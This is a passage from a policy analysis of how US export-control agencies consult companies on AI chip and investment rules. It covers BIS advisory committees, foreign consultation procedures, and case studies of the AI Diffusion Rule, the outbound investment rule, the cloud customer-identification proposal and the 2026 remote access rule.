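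Confidential briefings happen earlier but reach fewer people. In August 2026, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, published by Tom's Hardware, relayed a press report that Commerce could show trade groups a draft of the remote access rule as early as September. A company outside those groups would have had to rely on the press. Even a company with good contacts at BIS might not have reached the officials drafting the rule, since BIS later announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

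Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, Commerce can also require companies to answer surveys about their supply chains. A company that wilfully refuses risks a fine, and its managers risk prison. BIS used this power in 2024 to ask American manufacturers about older types of chips, and about half of them did not know where their chips came from. Because answers are compulsory, surveys can reach companies that would never hire a lobbyist, and they can reveal gaps in companies' own knowledge of their supply chains. They are of little use for judging whether a proposed control would work unless officials include questions about it.

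Licence talks are the only channel in which a company can usually count on an answer, but they cover only that company's sales, and competitors don't hear what officials said. These talks have also become harder. In March 2025 BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff to limit conversations with companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). A lawyer with chip-industry clients said BIS used to answer questions eventually, but "now, there's just radio silence". Two later law-firm accounts agree. Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026) reports that BIS curtailed staff contact with industry, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) adds that licensing also slowed, amid heavy staff turnover and a long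 government shutdown.

### Whether the advisory committees have been meeting

The technical advisory committees of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bring together officials and industry specialists to advise on control thresholds and on how BIS administers export controls. Until mid-2025, their meetings often began with long public sessions. At one in June 2025, a BIS employee told the audience about a planned rule, later issued as the Affiliates Rule, on subsidiaries of companies on export-restriction lists. Export Compliance Daily reported that by mid-September the public sessions of the five most recent meetings had each lasted less than a minute, with every telephone line muted; the session on 9 September lasted 36 seconds.

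The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then cancelled all seven meetings it had planned between 16 October and 9 December, according to the calendar in its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. The government shutdown ended on 12 November, so it could explain six of the cancellations but not the one in December.

The committee on emerging technology was scheduled to meet on 2 June 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce set aside 15 minutes for the public and up to six and a half hours for a closed session, and encouraged participants to name technologies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should control but doesn't. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the committee should meet at least every 120 days, which would have meant another meeting by 30 September. In late November, BIS listed no upcoming meetings of any committee.

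It also listed only two committees, down from six in 2025. One covers emerging technology. The other is new, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* gives its membership as "Coming soon". The committee that covered chips and computers is missing from the list, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) shows that BIS had renewed its charter until 2027. The committees apparently stopped meeting regularly in September 2025, and BIS issued its largest chip rule of 2026 when the most relevant one was no longer listed.

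People who used the public sessions disagree about how much companies have lost. Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official, told Export Compliance Daily that the sessions gave BIS views from outside the committees and gave companies guidance. Another former official remembered useful suggestions from two freight forwarders who had dialled in. But Felice Laird, a compliance consultant, pointed out that BIS's leaders rarely attended. In June 2025 she used a session to ask BIS to replace the AI Diffusion Rule or formally revoke it, but never received a reply. The sessions were probably more useful for explaining rules than for changing them.

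### British, European and Japanese procedures

Japanese companies have a clearer right to a response to their comments. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a ministry to publish a draft order, take comments from anyone for at least 30 days, and publish its response with reasons. The trade ministry released its draft controls on chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, accepted comments until late April, and brought the controls into force on 23 July. Because the draft was public, Chinese factories had 114 days to buy the machines before the controls took effect.

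The European Commission normally posts draft changes to EU rules online for four weeks of public feedback, except where it has little choice about the content. The 2021 dual-use regulation also created a group of national officials, whose chair consults exporters when the chair thinks it necessary. If a member state adds its own control under Article 9, it must notify the Commission and the other member states, but national law determines whether it must consult companies.

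In Britain, the Export Control Act 2002 does not require ministers to consult before they control a new item. Under government guidance, departments should publish a response within 12 weeks of a consultation or explain the delay, but the guidance isn't legally binding. British courts can still overturn a decision if ministers chose to consult but did so unfairly, for example by allowing too little time or making up their minds beforehand. The US Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives American exporters no comparable protection.

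### The case for asking early

Companies know how their products work, who resells them and which customers have unusual needs. They also must carry out most of the checks that a control depends on. If BIS had shown a few data-centre operators how it planned to count computing power in the remote access rule, one of them would probably have asked whether to add up the chips that unrelated Chinese customers rent at the same site. BIS now has to settle that question while companies are trying to comply.

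Early consultation can make a control stricter as well as easier to follow. A distributor may know that smugglers prefer a certain type of server, and a chip designer may see how a rival could get around a threshold. Officials are unlikely to hear this if they only ask companies whether they support the control.

### Stockpiling

The most serious objection is that buyers will use the warning to stock up. Chinese companies bought chipmaking machines in 2023 and memory in 2024 before controls took effect, and in November 2026 they rushed to reserve computing power abroad.

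Stockpiling during a consultation matters less the longer the control lasts. Suppose a Chinese company buys 10,000 chips a month and doubles its orders during a 60-day consultation, gaining 20,000 extra chips. If the control then blocks its purchases for two years, the stockpile replaces about 8% of the 240,000 chips it would have bought. If the control lasts only six months before designers find a way around it, the stockpile replaces a third. The supplier may also be unable to double its deliveries, as with Nvidia's newest chips when demand is high. Stockpiling is a bigger problem with memory because a buyer can store it and build it into processors later.

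Officials can avoid most stockpiling by imposing a control first and consulting while it is in force, which is the best argument for interim final rules. But an interim final rule does not expire automatically, so BIS can leave the comments unanswered. The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 22 months, most of them after BIS had promised not to enforce it. Making such rules expire after, say, 180 days unless BIS published a response to the comments would get companies an answer without giving buyers advance warning. For a product with only a few suppliers, BIS could send each of them an "is informed" letter to stop sales during a short consultation.

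### Self-interested advice and leaks

Companies have a reason to exaggerate the harm of restricting the products they sell. Outsiders can find it hard to judge whether a company is exaggerating, as the dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible shows. Companies may also support a control because it hurts their competitors. The licence requirement for five countries generally exempts American cloud companies, so they have less reason to complain about it than Malaysian ones.

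Officials can reduce this problem by separating technical questions from commercial ones. Engineers can say whether a firmware update could make a chip report its location and how many months the update would take. Officials can ask for written answers, compare them with those of rival companies, and have a government laboratory test the result. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so companies have a reason to be more careful in these answers than in a press release. A chip company's view should count for less on the commercial question of whether tracking is worth the lost sales.

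A draft rule is also valuable information. Since suppliers' shares tend to fall when BIS lists a customer, someone who knew about a listing in advance could make money by selling shares. A supplier could also hurry its shipments. BIS could limit these risks with a closed review of about ten working days:

1. Officials choose engineers and compliance staff from large and small companies, who agree not to share the draft, trade on it or bring forward shipments.
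2. The reviewers see the definitions and calculations, but not the countries or the start date.
3. BIS publishes the rule with a list of the reviewers and a summary of what they said, leaving out trade secrets.
4. Everyone else can comment before the rule becomes permanent.

The White House office that reviews major regulations already publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders, including who attended and which rule they discussed. BIS could keep a similar log and publish it only after the rule is out, so that buyers don't get advance warning.

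### Small companies, universities and the public

A closed review still favours people whom officials already know, and so does the emerging technology committee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) allows up to 50 members and calls for a balance of large and small firms, but every member must have or obtain a top-level security clearance. ECRA suggests that only half need clearances. BIS doesn't pay members or cover their travel, which is a minor expense for Nvidia but could keep out a start-up or a university researcher. The committee costs an estimated $27,498 a year, so the government could pay for some members' travel without spending much.

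Congress anticipated part of this problem in Section 1757 of ECRA, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which called for a plan to help small and medium-sized businesses through counselling and seminars. The section also allows the government to give security clearances and classified information to people responsible for a company's compliance. With that access, a small server distributor could learn why officials suspect a customer instead of guessing from a list of warning signs.

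Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, wants officials to consult universities, start-ups, civil society groups and allies as well as defence and intelligence agencies. *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* also proposes exemptions for academic and open-source work that meets defined safeguards. These groups may notice problems that a chip company would miss. A university has to decide which foreign students can see controlled designs, and volunteers who maintain open-source software have no legal department to apply for a licence. Human rights groups may know which police forces misuse surveillance tools. Their advice also reflects their own interests, since universities want to recruit foreign researchers and open-source developers want to publish.

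BIS has consulted academics in the past. A 2006 Federal Register notice set up a committee of up to 12 people from industry, academia and other fields to review the deemed-export rules. In 2021 BIS still described its advisory committees as including academics (Justia, *Bureau of Industry and Security April 28, 2021*), but its current description mentions only industry and government.

The U.S. Congress' *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill from April, would bring academics back. As introduced, it would require eight committees, including one on computing and AI, and divide the seats equally between national security experts, industry specialists and academics. Each committee would meet at least every 120 days, and Congress would receive the minutes within 30 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes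 to 1, according to the bill tracker LegiList. The introduced text reserves no seats for civil society or open-source developers, so they would have to qualify for a seat in one of the three groups or rely on written comments.

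## What consultation has changed

The usual argument for consulting companies is that they can point out work a control creates for no benefit. Suppose a licence requirement covers 100 sales, five of them to smugglers. If officials exempt 50 of the other sales, they halve the burden and still cover all five sales to smugglers. If the exempted 50 include four of those five, the burden falls by the same amount but only one sale to a smuggler is still covered. Companies have reason to ask for both kinds of exemption.

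Four American rules allow a rough test of how often consultation produces the first kind. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule and the remote access rule before the public had seen a draft of either. The Treasury published two notices before finishing its rule on investment in Chinese AI. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on identifying cloud customers but never completed it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

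The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement for some buyers. Companies in 18 favoured countries and territories, such as Japan and Germany, could generally buy chips without a licence. The existing restrictions on China and the other D:5 countries stayed in place, and most of the world fell into a middle tier.

BIS gave each middle-tier country a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Once licensed sales reached the cap, BIS would apply a presumption of denial to further applications. Small orders did not need a licence. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general approval that required them to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

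In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) complained that the Biden administration had written it "without formal industry consultation". It pointed out that India and Luxembourg had the same cap. It expected companies to apply early and for more chips than they needed, partly to use up the cap before their competitors could. The TPP of some members' products had almost quadrupled in two years, so a fixed cap would allow fewer chips with each generation. The cap of 790 million TPP allows about 22,000 B200s, at 36,000 TPP each.

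Nvidia and Oracle opposed the whole rule. Microsoft wanted to remove the caps but keep the security standards for data centres. Anthropic supported the rule and asked BIS to tighten it by lowering the number of chips a middle-tier customer could buy without a licence. Partner governments objected too. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, and two European commissioners responded that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted "more than twenty" NATO allies in that tier, though the correct number is 19.

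The association's detailed requests would have had quite different effects:

| Request | Likely effect on its own | What BIS eventually did |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the new tiers with the EAR's existing country groups | Lower burden, less coverage | Removed the tiers and went back to the older groups, plus five named countries |
| Stop counting the same chips against the cap at each stage of manufacturing | Lower burden, same coverage | Removed the caps |
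| Leave replacements for failed chips out of the cap | Lower burden, same coverage if the failed chips come back | Removed the caps |
| Allow small orders through distributors when the manufacturer knows the final user | Lower burden, some extra risk of resale | Removed the worldwide licence requirement |
| Let the licence exception for chip manufacturing cover repairs | Lower burden, probably the same coverage | Kept the exception |

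The second request shows the kind of error consultation can find. Chips often cross several borders before they are finished, and the association calculated that a batch with 0.9 million TPP of actual computing power could use up 2.7 million TPP of different countries' caps. Counting only finished chips would have fixed this error without making smuggling easier.

The first request is more concerning because the association described Country Groups A:5 and A:6 as low-risk, and A:6 includes Singapore, which BIS named as a diversion risk in November 2026. Moving both groups into the favoured tier would have relaxed BIS's controls on Singapore.

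On 13 May 2025, two days before the comment period closed, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it never had to choose among these requests. The association had filed a month early to give the Trump administration time to act, but a company that filed at the deadline was commenting on a rule BIS had already abandoned. BIS did not publish a response to the comments with its announcement, so it is hard to tell whether any particular objection affected the decision.

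The administration had other reasons to drop the rule. President Trump had promised in January to remove barriers to American AI, and he arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement to promote investment and technology deals. The caps would have limited chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had won relief from the rule but did not know what would replace it. BIS had published two versions of its announcement, one saying it had "announced" the rule's rescission and the other saying it had "initiated" it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. It also found that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself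 a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Companies therefore had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

BIS tried to replace the rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports. The blogger did not know why. Tom's Hardware describes a tiered licensing system that may be the same plan. It says Commerce dropped that system in March, after little more than a week, because American AI companies objected. If the two plans are the same, companies persuaded officials to drop a draft that the public had never seen, and outsiders cannot check whether the companies objected to the burden it imposed or to what it covered.

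CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes BIS's May 2026 guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries as a direct response to industry confusion.

Dropping the rule made more sense for some countries than for others. In Poland it mostly lowered the burden, because data centres no longer had to compete for a share of a national cap and there was little evidence that Polish buyers were sending chips to China. In Malaysia, already a known route for smuggling and remote rental, it also reduced coverage. A Malaysian company could buy 10,000 H100s without a licence, as long as it had no Chinese parent and the seller knew of no forbidden use. Eighteen months later BIS restored a licence requirement for Malaysia but not for Poland. It could have reached much the same result in May 2025 by keeping the requirement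 only where it had evidence of diversion.

The rule's history therefore gives only weak support to the case for consultation. Companies found real mistakes, but BIS responded by suspending the whole rule, including its protections. If BIS had published a draft earlier, it might have corrected the caps and kept licence requirements for the riskiest countries, but opponents might also have defeated the rule sooner.

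### The outbound investment rule

The Treasury took longer to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. It published an advance notice in August 2023, when President Biden ordered the restrictions, then a proposed rule in June 2024 and a final rule in October 2024. The restrictions took effect in January 2025, almost 17 months after the advance notice.

In the advance notice, the Treasury planned to restrict investments according to the AI system's intended use. It suggested banning investment in systems exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, and asked whether "exclusively" should be "primarily". Either word would be hard for investors to apply, because a company that makes facial recognition software may sell it to both phone makers and the police, and its managers may not know which market will be larger in two years. Investors asked for clearer definitions,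 including a definition of AI that would not cover every business that uses it.

The Treasury kept a test based on purpose but added one based on the computation used in training:

| | Advance notice, August 2023 | Proposed rule, June 2024 | Final rule, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on investment in developers of large models | No computing threshold | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations | 10^25 |
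| Ban for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No computing threshold | 10^23 or 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Duty to notify the Treasury | No computing threshold | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | 10^23 |

The Treasury published several options, which let companies work out what each would mean. A model such as DeepSeek's V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would trigger a ban under the lowest option for large models but only a notice under the final rule. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have avoided the ban under the highest option. The Treasury chose the middle option for bans on large models and the lowest for notices, so it would still learn about many deals it allowed.

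The final rule covers more than the August 2023 plan did. A test based only on purpose might have missed a general-purpose chatbot designed for ordinary customers, but under the final rule a deal involving one requires a notice if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Investors also have a specific number to ask about, although they need training records to check it. On AI models, consultation made the rule clearer and broader, which gave some certainty to commenters who wanted it but did not satisfy those who wanted fewer deals covered.

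The rule's treatment of passive investors is a better example of reducing the burden while keeping coverage similar. Pension funds and universities often invest in funds run by others and have no say in which companies the managers choose. In June 2024 the Treasury proposed two possible exceptions for these investors. The first would have exempted commitments of up to half of the fund's assets, and the second only commitments of up to $1 million.

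Suppose an American university wants to put $20 million into a $500 million Asian technology fund. The first option would have exempted the university even if the fund invested all its money in Chinese AI companies. The second would have required the university to examine the fund's plans. The final rule exempts commitments of up to $2 million, and larger ones if the fund agrees by contract not to use the investor's money for restricted deals. The university's lawyers can negotiate that clause instead of investigating dozens of companies.

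That promise does not stop the fund from making the same investment with a Saudi investor's money. But the Treasury is mainly concerned about American help for Chinese companies, and a passive investor gives little help beyond money. The contract keeps most of the coverage that matters to the Treasury and costs much less than a full investigation.

The long consultation gave investors time to complete deals before the restrictions began, but investments made early are less useful to a Chinese laboratory than chips stockpiled early. A laboratory that took American money in 2024 could not count on the investor's advice in 2026. Delay therefore weakened the Treasury's restrictions less than it would weaken BIS restrictions on memory or chipmaking machines.

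### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department's know-your-customer proposal began with an order President Trump signed in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rented American servers. Commerce asked for ideas in September 2021 and proposed a rule in January 2024. By then the Biden administration also wanted to learn which foreign customers were training powerful AI models.

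Commerce had already tried to reduce the burden. Each company could design its own identification programme to suit its risks, and Commerce could exempt a company that had a good programme for detecting abuse. Cloud companies and their trade groups still raised several objections before comments closed on 29 April 2024:

- The definition of covered services was too broad, because it went beyond rented servers to services such as content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages near users.
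- Checking every foreign account would be expensive and might send customers to foreign rivals.
- American companies would have to answer for checks carried out by resellers abroad.
- Companies could not easily tell which training runs to report without looking more closely at customers' private work.

A narrower definition of covered services or an exemption for small accounts could have lowered the burden considerably. If a cloud company has 10,000 foreign customers and only 100 rent enough chips to train a large model, checking just those 100 would cut the number of checks by 99% and lose little information about AI training. But it would be a poor way to find hackers, who may need only a single cheap server. Commerce could have split the proposal, requiring strict identity checks for customers who rent many AI chips and lighter checks for suspicious small accounts.

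The Biden administration did not issue a final rule in the almost nine months it had after the comment period closed, and President Trump then revoked the order behind the AI training reports. The proposed requirements did not take effect, so companies avoided the whole burden of complying and the government got none of the coverage.

The companies' objections may have stopped the proposal, but the timing fits other explanations equally well, such as officials working on more urgent chip rules before the election. The idea survived only in the customer checks that the Bureau of Industry and Security attached to its January 2026 licences for chip sales to China, and those checks do little to identify a foreign customer of an American cloud company.

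### The remote access rule

BIS issued the remote access rule in November 2026 without first publishing a draft. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on ECRA to skip prior notice and comment. The rule took effect three days after BIS released it.

People who follow export controls were surprised when BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

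Some companies knew that a rule was coming. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August that one was in preparation. Officials were reportedly considering showing trade groups a draft, but there is no public confirmation that the groups saw it. In November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process as saying that Commerce was finishing the rule.

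The August report, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, mentioned remote access through Thailand and Singapore. The final rule's remote access control applies to data centres worldwide, while its separate licence requirement for shipments names five countries. Officials may have broadened their plan after August, or the reporters may have given only two examples. Morrison Foerster writes that companies generally anticipated some parts of the rule but not others, which suggests any early consultation was narrow or incomplete.

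The origin of the exceptions is equally unclear. Their likely effects are easier to judge:

| Provision | Who benefits | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| American companies can receive chips in the five named countries without a licence if exporters file reports | American cloud companies and their suppliers | Lower burden, with similar coverage if the reports are accurate |
| Data centres can run commercial recommender systems for Chinese customers without a licence | Chinese online shops and social media companies, and their landlords | Lower burden, but less coverage because the same chips can train language models |
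| Data centres have 90 days to get a licence for existing Chinese customers | Operators with contracts already under way | Lower burden, with a delay in coverage until February 2027 |

The exception for American companies has a good security justification, because officials can more easily inspect their records and prosecute their managers. It also gives American cloud companies an advantage over Malaysian and Japanese rivals. They therefore had an obvious reason to ask for the exception, but neither this motive nor the security argument shows that they did.

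The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the recommender exception on security grounds and does not link it to a company's request. It has been more open about earlier rules. In the summary of its January 2025 foundry rule, BIS stated that it was acting "in response to requests from the public" for additional ways to check chips. In October 2023, it published answers to comments on part of its first AI chip rule, which it had issued a year earlier. Similar explanations for the 2026 exceptions would show whether officials were correcting a technical problem or accommodating a particular company.

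At least one known industry comment pointed towards broader controls. At the end of its April 2025 submission, the Semiconductor Industry Association noted that companies could use AI computing power without holding the chips, in ways that chip companies could not control. This accurately described the gap that BIS closed 19 months later, though there is no evidence that officials had the comment in mind. The association may have hoped that officials would regulate others instead, but the new rule also requires chip exporters to investigate their data-centre customers.

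The main consultation is now happening after the rule has taken effect. Companies can file confidential business information separately from their public comments, which may encourage an operator to describe a real customer contract. If BIS then changes the rule, outsiders will see only part of the evidence.

### Elections, scandals and trade talks

The rule that improved most clearly had two earlier notices, which is consistent with the idea that published drafts improve rules. But the rules also differed in urgency and in how much Republicans and Democrats agreed on them. The Treasury could take its time because investors' advice is hard to stockpile. Its programme survived the change of president, and Congress later gave it its own statute. The AI Diffusion Rule appeared a week before a new president took office and offended allies as well as companies, so even a year of consultation might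 not have saved it.

The Treasury ran the most open of the four processes in 2023 and 2024, but BIS named it as a co-author of the most closed one in 2026, so the contrast is not simply between a careful department and a careless one. Both the administration and the problem had changed in between.

A scandal probably affected the timing of the remote access rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also said that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. This pressure gave officials good reason to act quickly rather than circulate a draft that someone might call weak. The chairman of the House China committee welcomed the rule the day it came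 out, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

Trade talks, by contrast, may have delayed action. ABC News reports that Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, on the day BIS released the rule, and that he suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, diplomacy affected the timing more than any advice from data-centre operators about counting chips could have.

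A public comment shows what a company was willing to request openly, but a private meeting with a cabinet secretary may matter more and leave no record. A company can also get what it asked for because officials had already decided to do it. To show that consultation caused a change, researchers would ideally need the draft from before the meeting, the company's request and the reasons for the revision. The Treasury published enough to make that comparison for parts of its investment rule, but almost all of this evidence is missing for the March 2026 replacement rule and the remote access exceptions.

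The effect of consultation will be easier to judge after the comments due on 19 January 2027, because BIS has already published the text that companies want to change. If BIS explains how to count several Chinese customers at one site and keeps the limit at 12 million TPP, it could reduce the burden on companies with little or no loss of coverage, depending on the counting method it chooses. If BIS raises the limit to 24 million, operators will need fewer licences, but a Chinese laboratory will be able to rent about 1,520 H100s at each unconnected site instead of 760.
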